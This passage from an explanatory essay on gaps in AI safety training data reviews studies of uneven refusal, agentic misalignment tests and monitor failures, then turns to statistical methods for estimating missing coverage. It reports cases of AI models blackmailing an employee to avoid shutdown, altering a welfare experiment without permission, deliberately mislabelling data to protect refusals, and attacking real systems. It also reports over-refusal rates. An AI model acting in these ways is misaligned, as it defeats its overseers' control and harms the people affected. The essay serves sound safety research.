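If a model's safety data contained many attacks on other groups but few on disabled people, attacks on disabled people would fall into a gap in the data's coverage. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models for uneven protection, using English prompts about 13 demographic groups.

Some models refused harmless prompts more often when the prompts were about certain groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3 percent of harmless prompts about Jewish people, compared with 8.6 percent of harmless prompts overall. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish.

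Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than they protect racial and religious groups. They suggest that safety datasets concentrate on publicly prominent groups and neglect attacks on disabled people, but acknowledge that they can't verify this from the models' behaviour.

The evidence that models protect groups unequally is reasonable, but the evidence that many models share a gap about disability is weak. In the paper's own results by group, Airavata, an Indian model, produced harmful content for 9.0 percent of hostile prompts about mental disability and for between 2.6 and 5.7 percent of those about each other group. Mental disability was not clearly the worst-protected group in any other model. A small DeepSeek model had a rate of 0.05 percent for mental disability and 0.59 percent for Jewish people. Rates this low also depend on which model does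 the grading. One grading model put Llama 3.1 8B's overall rate of harmful compliance at 0.11 percent, and another put it at 1.12 percent.

Hasan and Biswas's more robust finding is that how often a model refused harmless prompts was nearly unrelated to how often it complied with harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.03 across the models. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that refuses often is safe. On one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.7 percent of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7 percent of harmful ones.

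### From chat to tools

The best-documented gap is between conversation and action. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models acted as agents in fictional companies. Each test gave the model a goal and an unethical way to protect it. In the best-known test, the model reads company emails and learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments at the time. However, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test, which makes the results harder to dismiss as role-play.

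Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for this behaviour. Alignment training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment data was ordinary chat without tool use, which had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat.

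Part of Kutasov and colleagues' case is that further reinforcement learning made the models better behaved. If the rewards had been encouraging blackmail, more training should have made it more common. This is better evidence against the first explanation than the second, because the runs they describe used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness. They also put a smaller model through a reduced version of the usual training, concentrating on alignment data. Misalignment fell only slightly and levelled off early, as one would expect if the model could learn little from the data about acting as an agent.

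Researchers tested whether Claude was falling back on pretraining, treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it by acting like an AI from science fiction. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, they replaced the name Claude with randomly chosen names. Misalignment was quite common under the name Claude but much more common under the other names, which suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude.

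They then took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of fiction about well-behaved AIs. The stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios. After the same general chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than a comparison model. The result shows that what a model learns from documents affects how it behaves in these tests. It doesn't prove that missing safety data caused the original problem, since extra training can correct a fault with another cause.

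In the most direct test of the gap, Kutasov and colleagues changed the setting of the prompts but not the requests. They started with safety training tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, usually with no system prompt or a very short one. To some of these tasks they added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present, so the model got no practice at acting on its own. Mixing in these altered tasks still made the model improve faster on the agent tests.

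The size of this effect is unclear. The introduction to their longer account calls the reduction in misalignment substantial, while the results section describes "a small but significant improvement" in the speed of learning. They also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. In Herd's terms, they broadened the data mainly in ways that shouldn't change the answer, which helped a little with decisions still missing from the data.

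Tests on other companies' models show a similar gap between words and actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was plain chat and another offered tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions. The table's last column is calculated from their overall rates.

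| Model | Refused the harmful request in chat | Unsafe tool call after refusing in chat | Unsafe tool call after not refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Models acted more safely when they refused in chat, though the difference was small for Qwen3. Command R looks safest partly because it seldom used tools. It called one for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. A system prompt with explicit safety reminders cut Gemma's rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25 to 3 percent, but hardly changed Mistral's.

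The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. The results also don't show what was in these models' safety training. But they fit the Claude 4 case and a similar finding in *Mind the GAP* (2026), which found that some models refused in their written answer but still made the forbidden tool call.

Training on written refusals can carry over to tool calls. In a small pilot for *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), it reduced harmful tool calls in three combinations of model and training method without affecting the harmless calls in the test. Other models failed in various ways, including two that stopped using the tool even for harmless requests. Each result comes from a single training run, so the pilot shows that carry-over is possible but not how common it is.

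### Does training have to include every situation?

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to correct Claude 4's behaviour by adding the kinds of prompts its training may have missed. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the AI had behaved well. This lowered the average misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 percent across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

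The researchers got much better results by changing the responses. They added an instruction to the system prompt when generating the responses, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and be open about uncertainty, then removed it before training. The model had already declined to misbehave in the earlier examples, but now it was more likely to explain why. Misalignment fell to about 3 percent, or about 1 percent with a larger set of 85 million tokens.

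The "difficult advice" set described earlier, in which only the user faces a dilemma, produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens. Kutasov and colleagues also tested versions of the set made without some of the steps.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, responses that also give reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
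| Near-copies, responses that also give reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice without revising the prompts | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice without rewriting the responses | – | 19% |

These results don't fit a simple coverage explanation well. Training on near-copies of the tests alone removed about a third of the problem, but it should have removed most of it if Claude had failed only because its training lacked such situations. Revising the advice prompts made no detectable difference, while leaving out the final rewrite of the responses lost nearly all the benefit. In survey terms, this looks more like measurement error than coverage error, since the developer had included the right situations but recorded a poor answer to them.

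The choice of prompts may still matter despite these results. Kutasov and colleagues chose the advice topics by starting from the behaviour that worried them, so the prompts differed from the tests in format but were close to them in subject. Nobody tried the same rewriting on responses to prompts about an unrelated subject, such as cooking. The 3 million tokens of advice data and the 85 million tokens of near-copies also differ in how their responses were produced. The advice responses were rewritten against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, while the responses to the near-copies came from a different procedure. Some of the 28-fold reduction in tokens may therefore be due to better responses rather than to the distance between the prompts and the tests.

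Training on near-copies can also spoil the test, because it brings the test inside the frame, so a good score is weak evidence about the failure rate elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that wasn't trained on them. In the experiments on Sonnet 4, the model trained on difficult advice also did best on a broader set of automated alignment tests.

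### Teaching the reasons instead of more cases

If explanations matter more than examples, a developer might teach the principles directly. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried this with two open Qwen models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. After pretraining, they trained the models on synthetic documents that discussed a specification of the models' intended behaviour and the reasons for it, and then on single-turn chat examples of good behaviour. They tested the models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced.

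Training on both the documents and the chat examples reduced misalignment from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. Chat examples that included written reasoning, without the documents, left it at 48 and 14 percent. The chat examples contained no tools or long tasks, so the models had improved in a setting they hadn't practiced. But Li and colleagues had written their specification specifically to give guidance on self-preservation and protecting goals, so the documents did cover the subject of the test.

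One experiment compared explanations directly with wider coverage. Three specifications shared the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third added many subrules and was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misalignment, but explanations reduced one fault more, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify doing harm. In one Qwen model, the rate of this fault fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and to 12 percent with subrules. In the other, it fell from 6 percent to 0 with explanations and to 2 percent with subrules.

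More chat examples can also reduce the advantage of documents. When Li and colleagues increased the chat data to as many as 80,000 examples, one of the models did about as well with written reasoning alone as with documents added. Both versions had almost no failures on that test, so a harder test might still show a difference between them.

OpenAI reported much less encouraging results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), which compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another trained on documents about AIs that choose badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

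On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less closely related to the documents. On most of the chat tests, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one chat test, the copy trained on badly behaved AIs did better. On tests of agents, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped in chat by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

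The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues found that documents without later alignment training achieved far less than the two together, so OpenAI may have tested the weaker half of the method. The documents also differed: OpenAI's documents described AIs making a choice in a fictional scenario, while Anthropic's discussed the company's constitution at length and included stories about a character's motives. In Anthropic's experiments, a large set of such documents reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and models that started out better aligned stayed better aligned through later reinforcement learning. Determining how much each difference matters would take an experiment with both kinds of document and the same later training.

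### Unfamiliar kinds of failure

Varied training data might eventually make a model robust even in situations very different from those it was trained on. The most careful test of this idea concerns monitors, separate models that read conversations and flag unsafe ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) removed seven kinds of failure from the data they used to train their own monitors, so they could be sure those failures were new to the monitors.

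Each monitor was set to raise false alarms on 1 percent of familiar, safe conversations. One typical monitor caught 91 percent of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, but an average of 39 percent across the seven new kinds. It caught 83 percent of responses in which the assistant tried to control the user, 37 percent of those involving scheming, and almost none of those involving insecure code or deception about tools.

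Feng and colleagues then added some of the missing failures to the training data. This can help just because two kinds of failure are alike. For instance, two of the seven kinds involved deception about tools, and training on one helped with the other. To test whether variety itself helps, they compared two setups for each kind of failure. In one, six monitors each trained on a different one of the other six kinds, and a conversation counted as caught if any of them flagged it. In the other, a single monitor trained on all six. If the single monitor catches more, training on varied failures together has a benefit that training on any one kind does not.

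The single monitor did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but about the same on most of the others. The comparison slightly understates the value of variety, because six monitors, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, can together raise false alarms on up to 6 percent of safe conversations. Even so, Feng and colleagues have good reason to advise developers not to rely on variety alone. Their results are about recognising bad behaviour, and a model that must avoid it may generalise differently.

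*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) is a less clear example than it first appears. The researchers trained a Qwen model to refuse dangerous requests supportively in five domains: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons and violence. They paired 8,019 prompts with only 14 handwritten responses, which they kept general so that each could serve many prompts. On XSTest, a set of short safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, the trained model refused 17 percent of the unsafe prompts, compared with 59 percent for the original model. *PSYCHOSAFE* concludes that the training generalises poorly beyond its five domains.

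Another result from the same study suggests that the trained model was safe in more than five domains. On SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm, it complied with none of the unsafe requests, while the original model complied with 17 percent. The two benchmarks used different grading models, and the XSTest grader may have misclassified some supportive refusals as help. That would also explain why the trained model appeared to refuse fewer safe prompts than the original (3.6 percent, down from 13.2), which is surprising after training only on refusals.

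The evidence of a problem is stronger inside the five domains. After training, the relevance of the model's replies fell from 3.90 to 3.37 on a five-point scale. The model sometimes treated a factual question as a crisis, or a victim as someone planning violence. The prompts covered these subjects in thousands of ways, but 14 responses were too few to teach the model these distinctions.

Newer Claude models still fail in situations that researchers have only recently thought to test. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a search for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one, an AI lab plans an experiment that raises concerns about the welfare of AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.5 did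 so in 8, though both told the team what they had done.

In another test, Claude models had to label whether a different model had followed its instructions. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always that it hadn't. When the prompt said that the label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequences, the model gave the wrong label 17 percent of the time. Lynch and colleagues chose these scenarios because they produced failures, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The results also can't show whether the models' training lacked similar situations. They do show that a model can get a perfect score on a well-known test and still fail often on a new one.

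Some failures have now happened outside simulations. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises that they had been told were simulated. When Anthropic later altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Few developers would have thought to write training prompts about a simulation that turns out to be real, but the attack after this change suggests that confusion about the setting was not the only cause.

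## How can the share of missed situations be estimated?

To calculate the bias from an incomplete frame, a developer needs *u*, the failure rate in uncovered conversations, and *w*, their share of all conversations. Experiments like those on tool use and blackmail give some idea of *u*. Finding *w* requires counting uncovered conversations, which mainly takes a random sample of real conversations.

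### An audit, step by step

Suppose the developer of the Cebu chatbot has 50,000 synthetic prompts for alignment training and wants to know what share of the chatbot's traffic they miss.

The developer first defines the population by choosing a unit, a period, the products and the weights. Here the population is all conversations held in October in the chat app or the form-filling product, each weighted equally.

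Next, the developer randomly draws a reference sample of 2,000 of those conversations. The sample shouldn't be limited to conversations that users chose to rate or that a safety filter flagged, because selection would then depend on their content. The developer also shouldn't remove near-duplicates. If 60 people asked about box 12, the sample should reflect all 60.

The third step is to divide user situations into cells. Conversations in the same cell should call for the same kind of response, so the cells should be divided by whatever can change the right response, such as topic, language, length of history, tools, and whether the user asks about the important issue or only mentions it. The developer should define the cells before looking at the synthetic prompts, because boundaries drawn afterwards can easily hide gaps in coverage.

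A model then sorts the real conversations and the synthetic prompts into cells, using the same instructions for both and no labels showing which are real. People check some of its classifications, especially in the rare cells.

Finally, the developer marks every cell that contains fewer than five synthetic prompts. The cutoff is a judgment. A lone prompt may be a sorting mistake, and a model may not learn much from two or three. Suppose that 130 of the 2,000 real conversations fall in marked cells. The estimated share is 130 / 2,000 = 6.5 percent, with a standard error of

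√(0.065 × 0.935 / 2,000) = 0.0055,

or 0.55 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 5.4 to 7.6 percent.

That interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, and other errors can be larger. If the 2,000 conversations came from 500 people with four each, and each person's conversations always fell in the same cell, the sample would be only as informative as 500 independent conversations, and the interval would run from 4.3 to 8.7 percent. Sorting errors can matter more. A model that sorts by the form and misses the pills will put the woman in Cebu in a well-filled cell. If it missorted four in ten of the conversations that belong in marked cells in this way, and never made the opposite mistake, the true share would be 10.8 percent.

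The 130 conversations also make good test cases. If the trained model fails in four of them, its failure rate there is about 3 percent, with an interval from roughly 1 to 8 percent. This gives an imprecise but measured value for *u*, which was assumed in the earlier worked example.

### When no case turns up

A sample, like a prompt set, can miss a kind of conversation by chance. If that kind makes up a share *p* of traffic, the chance of seeing none in *n* draws is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who finds no case in 2,000 conversations can be 95 percent confident that the share is below 0.15 percent, which still allows up to 1,500 cases per million conversations.

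This is weak assurance for rare and serious situations. In the earlier example, one conversation in a thousand mentioned a medical danger in passing, so a sample of 2,000 has a 14 percent chance of containing none. To show that something occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations, a developer would need about 300,000 conversations without a case.

The same rule helps to distinguish a chance miss from a gap in the frame. If none of the 50,000 synthetic prompts fall in a cell, the generator probably produces prompts of that kind less than 6 times in 100,000. If 1 percent of real conversations fall in that cell, that rate is less than a 160th of the natural one, and drawing more prompts is a poor remedy.

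### How finely to draw the cells

The 6.5 percent depends on how the developer defines the cells as well as on the prompts. If the developer sorts by topic alone, the woman in Cebu falls under "insurance forms", which may have hundreds of synthetic prompts, so her situation counts as covered. If the cells are so narrow that each real conversation has its own, nearly all traffic counts as uncovered.

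Sorting the same prompts into finer categories can create a coverage gap. Twenty topics, ten languages, four lengths and a division by tool use make 1,600 cells, so 50,000 prompts average about 31 per cell. Adding five emotional states and four age groups raises the number of cells to 32,000. If a cell needs at least five prompts to count as covered, 50,000 prompts can cover at most 10,000 cells, leaving at least 22,000 short however well the generator works.

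One safeguard is to report the share for several levels of detail. Another is to repeat the count with real conversations in place of the synthetic ones. The developer draws another 50,000 conversations from the logs and measures what share of the original 2,000 fall in cells with fewer than five of the new conversations. If that share is 2 percent, very roughly 2 of the 6.5 points come from narrow cells and the rest from the generator.

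The cells can also be defined by what would fix a failure. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest that a tester could count a failure as new only if the fixes already in place would not prevent it. By analogy, two user situations would share a cell if training on one could be expected to correct the model's behaviour in the other. This takes more judgment than sorting by topic, but it ignores distinctions that don't affect the model's behaviour.

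### Missed situations and invented ones

The audit measures undercoverage but not overcoverage. The machine learning terms recall and precision describe both. Recall is the share of real conversations that fall in cells the synthetic set fills adequately, which is 93.5 percent in the example. Precision is the share of synthetic prompts that fall in cells that also contain real conversations.

Both need a cutoff for what counts as adequate. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids one by comparing the two sets' shares in every cell. If *P*(*c*) is the share of real conversations in cell *c* and *Q*(*c*) is the share of synthetic prompts, the forward divergence is

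KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*c*) · ln( *P*(*c*) / *Q*(*c*) ),

and the backward divergence swaps *P* and *Q*. Both are zero when the shares match. Forward divergence is high when users often do something that the generator rarely produces, and backward divergence is high when the generator often produces something that users rarely do.

The table gives an invented example with three cells. For recall and precision, a cell counts as filled if it holds at least 2 percent of the set.

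| | Short questions | Long conversations | Staged dilemmas | Recall | Precision | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 60% | 39% | 1% | – | – | – | – |
| Generator A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 60% | 99% | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Generator B | 36% | 24% | 40% | 100% | 60% | 0.46 | 1.18 |

Generator A produces almost no long conversations. Its forward divergence is 0.60 · ln(0.60/0.98) + 0.39 · ln(0.39/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(1), or −0.29 + 1.43 + 0 = 1.13, and the only positive term is the one for long conversations. Generator B covers every type of situation, but two-fifths of its prompts are dilemmas that users rarely bring.

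If generator A wrote no long conversations, the forward divergence would be infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by smoothing, which means adding a small amount to every cell, but the result then depends on how much they add. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the Warsaw study used, compares each set with the average of the two and is always finite.

### Twenty-four simulated users

The most thorough comparison of this kind concerns user simulators rather than training prompts. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from the English part of WildChat. A model summarised what each user wanted, and each of 24 simulators then pursued the same goals in conversation with a Qwen assistant. The simulators' instructions stated that people make typos, are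 lazy about typing and give information bit by bit.

To derive the cells from the data, the researchers had a model describe each user's behaviour under six headings, including their style, how they made requests, how they responded to answers and how much background they gave. Two of the headings classified the function of each message, such as asking, rejecting or thanking. The researchers then converted the descriptions into numerical representations of their meaning and used an algorithm to group them into 500 clusters.

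They also measured how much real users differ from one another. They matched each real conversation with one by a different user who had a similar goal, then compared the two sets of real conversations in the same way. The table shows this baseline and 11 of the 24 simulators, including the closest and the furthest on each task.

| User | Coding: forward KL | Coding: backward KL | Coding: Jensen–Shannon | Writing: forward KL | Writing: backward KL | Writing: Jensen–Shannon |
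|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.246 | 0.482 | 0.471 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM (trained simulator) | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.247 | 0.514 | 0.519 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.248 | 0.482 | 0.489 | 0.479 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.311 | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.537 | 0.547 | 0.545 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.358 | 0.353 | 0.343 | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
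| UserLM (trained simulator) | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.349 | 0.392 | 0.424 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.394 | 0.378 | 0.387 | 0.581 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.435 | 0.427 | 0.423 | 0.598 | 0.610 | 0.608 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.438 | 0.430 | 0.427 | 0.605 | 0.608 | 0.613 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.471 | 0.456 | 0.469 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.584 | 0.591 | 0.608 | 0.630 | 0.642 | 0.660 |

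In coding, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the best simulator and real users was about 9 times the divergence between real users and other real users. In writing, it was about 20 times. UserLM's lead in writing is suspect because its developers trained it on WildChat. Forward and backward divergence are similar for most simulators, so these simulators miss real behaviour about as much as they produce behaviour that real users don't show.

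The KL figures are useful for comparing rows but not as absolute amounts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences. For GPT-5.4 in coding, that limit is 0.13, but the table gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.248. The researchers smoothed the KL figures, which must have shrunk them considerably.

Larger models were not reliably better. Only the Gemma and gpt-oss families improved consistently with size, and the smaller Llama model beat the larger one. Mehri and colleagues also compared Qwen3.5 4B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Research on narrowing in generated text had lacked such a comparison. On the writing task, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rose from 0.557 before post-training to 0.609 after it. This fits the idea that training a model to be a good assistant makes it worse at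 playing an ordinary user, but the result comes from one pair of models on one task.

The researchers examined the contents of the clusters for Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding. The simulator did well at asking for alternatives, rejecting proposed solutions and pointing out errors, but it missed terse, businesslike messages and blunt orders. It also invented enthusiasm, thanks, greetings and goodbyes, much like the polite simulated customers in the τ-bench studies.

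Several checks support the method. Fifteen people saw three behaviour descriptions at a time, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The ranking of simulators barely changed with other clustering algorithms (rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98) or with 50 to 2,000 clusters (0.94 to 1.00). It changed somewhat more with other ways of representing the descriptions as numbers (0.80 to 0.97).

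Stable rankings are enough for choosing a simulator, but to estimate *w*, a developer needs the size of the gap between simulated and real users to be stable, and rankings can stay the same while every gap doubles. One result suggests that the size is not very stable. When the researchers compared the raw conversations instead of the behaviour descriptions, all the simulators appeared close to real users. They attribute this to shared vocabulary, which is plausible because real and simulated users had the same goals, but the size of the gap still depends on what the cells describe.

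Some of the gap may also come from the use of different assistants. The real users talked to older ChatGPT models and the simulators talked to Qwen, and people respond differently to different assistants. The real-user baseline doesn't correct for this, since both of its halves came from ChatGPT. The goal summaries also left out background that the real users had. Neither problem seems likely to explain a ninefold difference, but both make the exact figures less certain.

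### Estimating what a sample has not shown

A reference sample will itself miss some cells. There is a simple estimate of how much traffic they hold. If *f*₁ is the number of cells that appear exactly once in a sample of *n* conversations, the chance that the next conversation falls in a cell not yet seen is about

*f*₁ / *n*.

This chance is called the missing mass, and the formula is the Good–Turing estimate. I. J. Good published it in 1953 after working on it with Alan Turing to break codes at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) gives the reasoning behind it. If one conversation is removed from the sample, its cell is missing from the rest only if that cell appeared once. So *f*₁ / *n* is the share of conversations that would have been new to the rest of the sample.

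Suppose that 90 cells each appear exactly once in the developer's 2,000 conversations. Then about 4.5 percent of traffic falls in cells that don't appear in the sample. The developer doesn't need to add this to the 6.5 percent, because the audit counts every conversation in a marked cell, however rare, and so on average gives rare cells their proper weight. But the unseen cells do limit repair, because the developer can't write seeds for a cell that nobody has seen.

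Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an error bound for the estimate. With probability at least 1 − *γ*, it differs from the true missing mass by no more than

1/*n* + 2.42 · √( ln(4/*γ*) / *n* ).

At 95 percent confidence, this bound is 11.4 percentage points for 2,000 conversations and 1.6 points for 100,000. It holds for any distribution and is cautious. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case expected squared error is between 0.608/*n* and 0.617/*n*, so a typical error in that case is about 1.8 points for 2,000 conversations. The developer's 4.5 percent is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the true share is that low.

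When the missing mass is tiny, even a small absolute error can be many times the true value. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample, without some assumption about how quickly the probabilities of rare categories decline. A developer therefore can't use this formula alone to determine whether unseen emergencies make up one conversation in 10,000 or one in a million.

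In very small samples, a single answer can also change the estimate noticeably. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model answered the same question 15 times, and three of its six distinct answers appeared only once. The estimate is 3/15, or 20 percent, but it would have been 4/15, or 27 percent, if four answers had appeared only once.

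If a developer keeps sampling until the estimate looks low enough, an interval calculated for one fixed sample is no longer valid. The method of Li, Hays and colleagues gives an upper bound that holds no matter how often the developer checks it. It applies to unseen kinds of failure rather than unseen situations. In a simulation based on about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, where failures fell into 538 categories, it took an average of 3,045 sessions for the bound to drop below 10 percent. When a model did most of the labelling and people checked a portion, people had to label only 896 sessions, but the test needed 8,943 in total. A bound much lower than 10 percent would take far more sessions.

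### Why the estimate misleads on synthetic prompts

Applied to the prompt set, the same formula estimates the probability that the next synthetic prompt will fall in a cell the set doesn't yet contain. Suppose that 100 cells appear exactly once among the 50,000 synthetic prompts. The Good–Turing estimate is then 0.2 percent, but this doesn't show that the set covers 99.8 percent of the situations that arise in actual use.

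But 0.2 percent is the chance that the *next synthetic prompt* falls in a new cell, so it reflects only the generator's own rare outputs. If the generator never writes a conversation with forty earlier messages, such conversations add nothing to *f*₁. A set of five million prompts might have almost no cells that appear once, and the estimate would approach zero while those real conversations remained uncovered. The Warsaw study's synthetic questions, for example, left out the academic calendar.

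*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) describes the same mistake in software testing. Engineers apply the formula to fuzzing, in which a program feeds random inputs to software until something breaks. The result is the chance that the fuzzer will hit a new bug, which depends on how it generates inputs. Engineers can use the same arithmetic to estimate how many users will meet a new bug, but they need counts from users, because the result describes whoever or whatever produced the sample. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula properly to a model's own output, using repeated answers to one question to estimate how many different answers that model would give.

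Even with counts from users, the estimate errs on the high side only on average, so it isn't the guaranteed upper bound that the title of Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas's paper suggests. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs, it was at least as high as the true value in 53 percent of samples of 25 reports and 57 percent of samples of 50. They also warn against using public bug lists, which usually record each bug once no matter how many people met it. Removing near-duplicates from a reference sample causes much the same problem.

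Reweighting can sometimes correct for test tasks drawn from a different distribution than real use. Li, Hays and colleagues allow this if the ratio between each task's probability in real use and its probability in the test is known and stays below some limit. A developer who deliberately oversamples emergencies can meet that condition. Neither reweighting nor oversampling can make up for situations that the generator cannot produce.

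### Blind-spot mass

A prompt set may contain a situation and still have too few examples of it. In April 2026, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extended the idea of missing mass to cover this. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of state *x* in deployment and *N*(*x*) the number of times it appears in a dataset of size *n*. Blind-spot mass is

*B*ₙ(*τ*) = Σ *P*(*x*) · **1**{*N*(*x*) < *τ*},

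where **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. It adds up the probability of every state with fewer than *τ* examples. With *τ* = 1 it is the missing mass, and with *τ* = 5 it uses the same cutoff as the audit. Pal and colleagues also propose a version that multiplies each term by a weight for risk, which suits a developer who cares more about harm than frequency.

The definition is sound, but their way of estimating it assumes that the dataset is a random sample from deployment, so that both the counts and the probabilities can come from the same data. A synthetic prompt set breaks that assumption, and the resulting figure would again describe the generator. The audit avoids this by taking *N*(*x*) from the synthetic prompts and *P*(*x*) from the real conversations. Its 6.5 percent figure estimates blind-spot mass at *τ* = 5.

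Estimation is also difficult when the data do come from deployment. Pal and colleagues present the Good–Turing estimate, but their results use the observed share *N*(*x*)/*n* in place of *P*(*x*). A state that never appeared then has an estimated probability of zero, so at *τ* = 1 the estimated missing share would always be zero. At *τ* = 5, their calculation counts the observations in states that appeared one to four times. The Good–Turing estimate also counts those in states that appeared exactly five times, to make up for the states that didn't appear at all.

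The measure was tested on data from wearable motion sensors and hospital records, not on prompts or conversations. In one public sensor dataset, the states were at first 14 activities. Dividing these by the tilt of the sensor gave 44 states, and dividing those by the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the data were the same.

Their main result is that blind-spot mass at *τ* = 5 was 94.9 percent for both another set of sensor data and 275 hospital admissions. The match is weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that most states are thinly covered in many fields. For the hospital data, the states were four-digit diagnosis codes, and only about 14 of the 275 admissions had a code that occurred five or more times, which is unsurprising in such a small sample. For the sensor data, the researchers used an especially fine division into states,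 which they applied only in this comparison. The 1,674 recordings covered just 12 activities, or about 140 recordings each, so a coarser division would have given a far lower figure. A developer could get 95 percent from almost any prompt set by making the cells small enough.

### Comparing two generators

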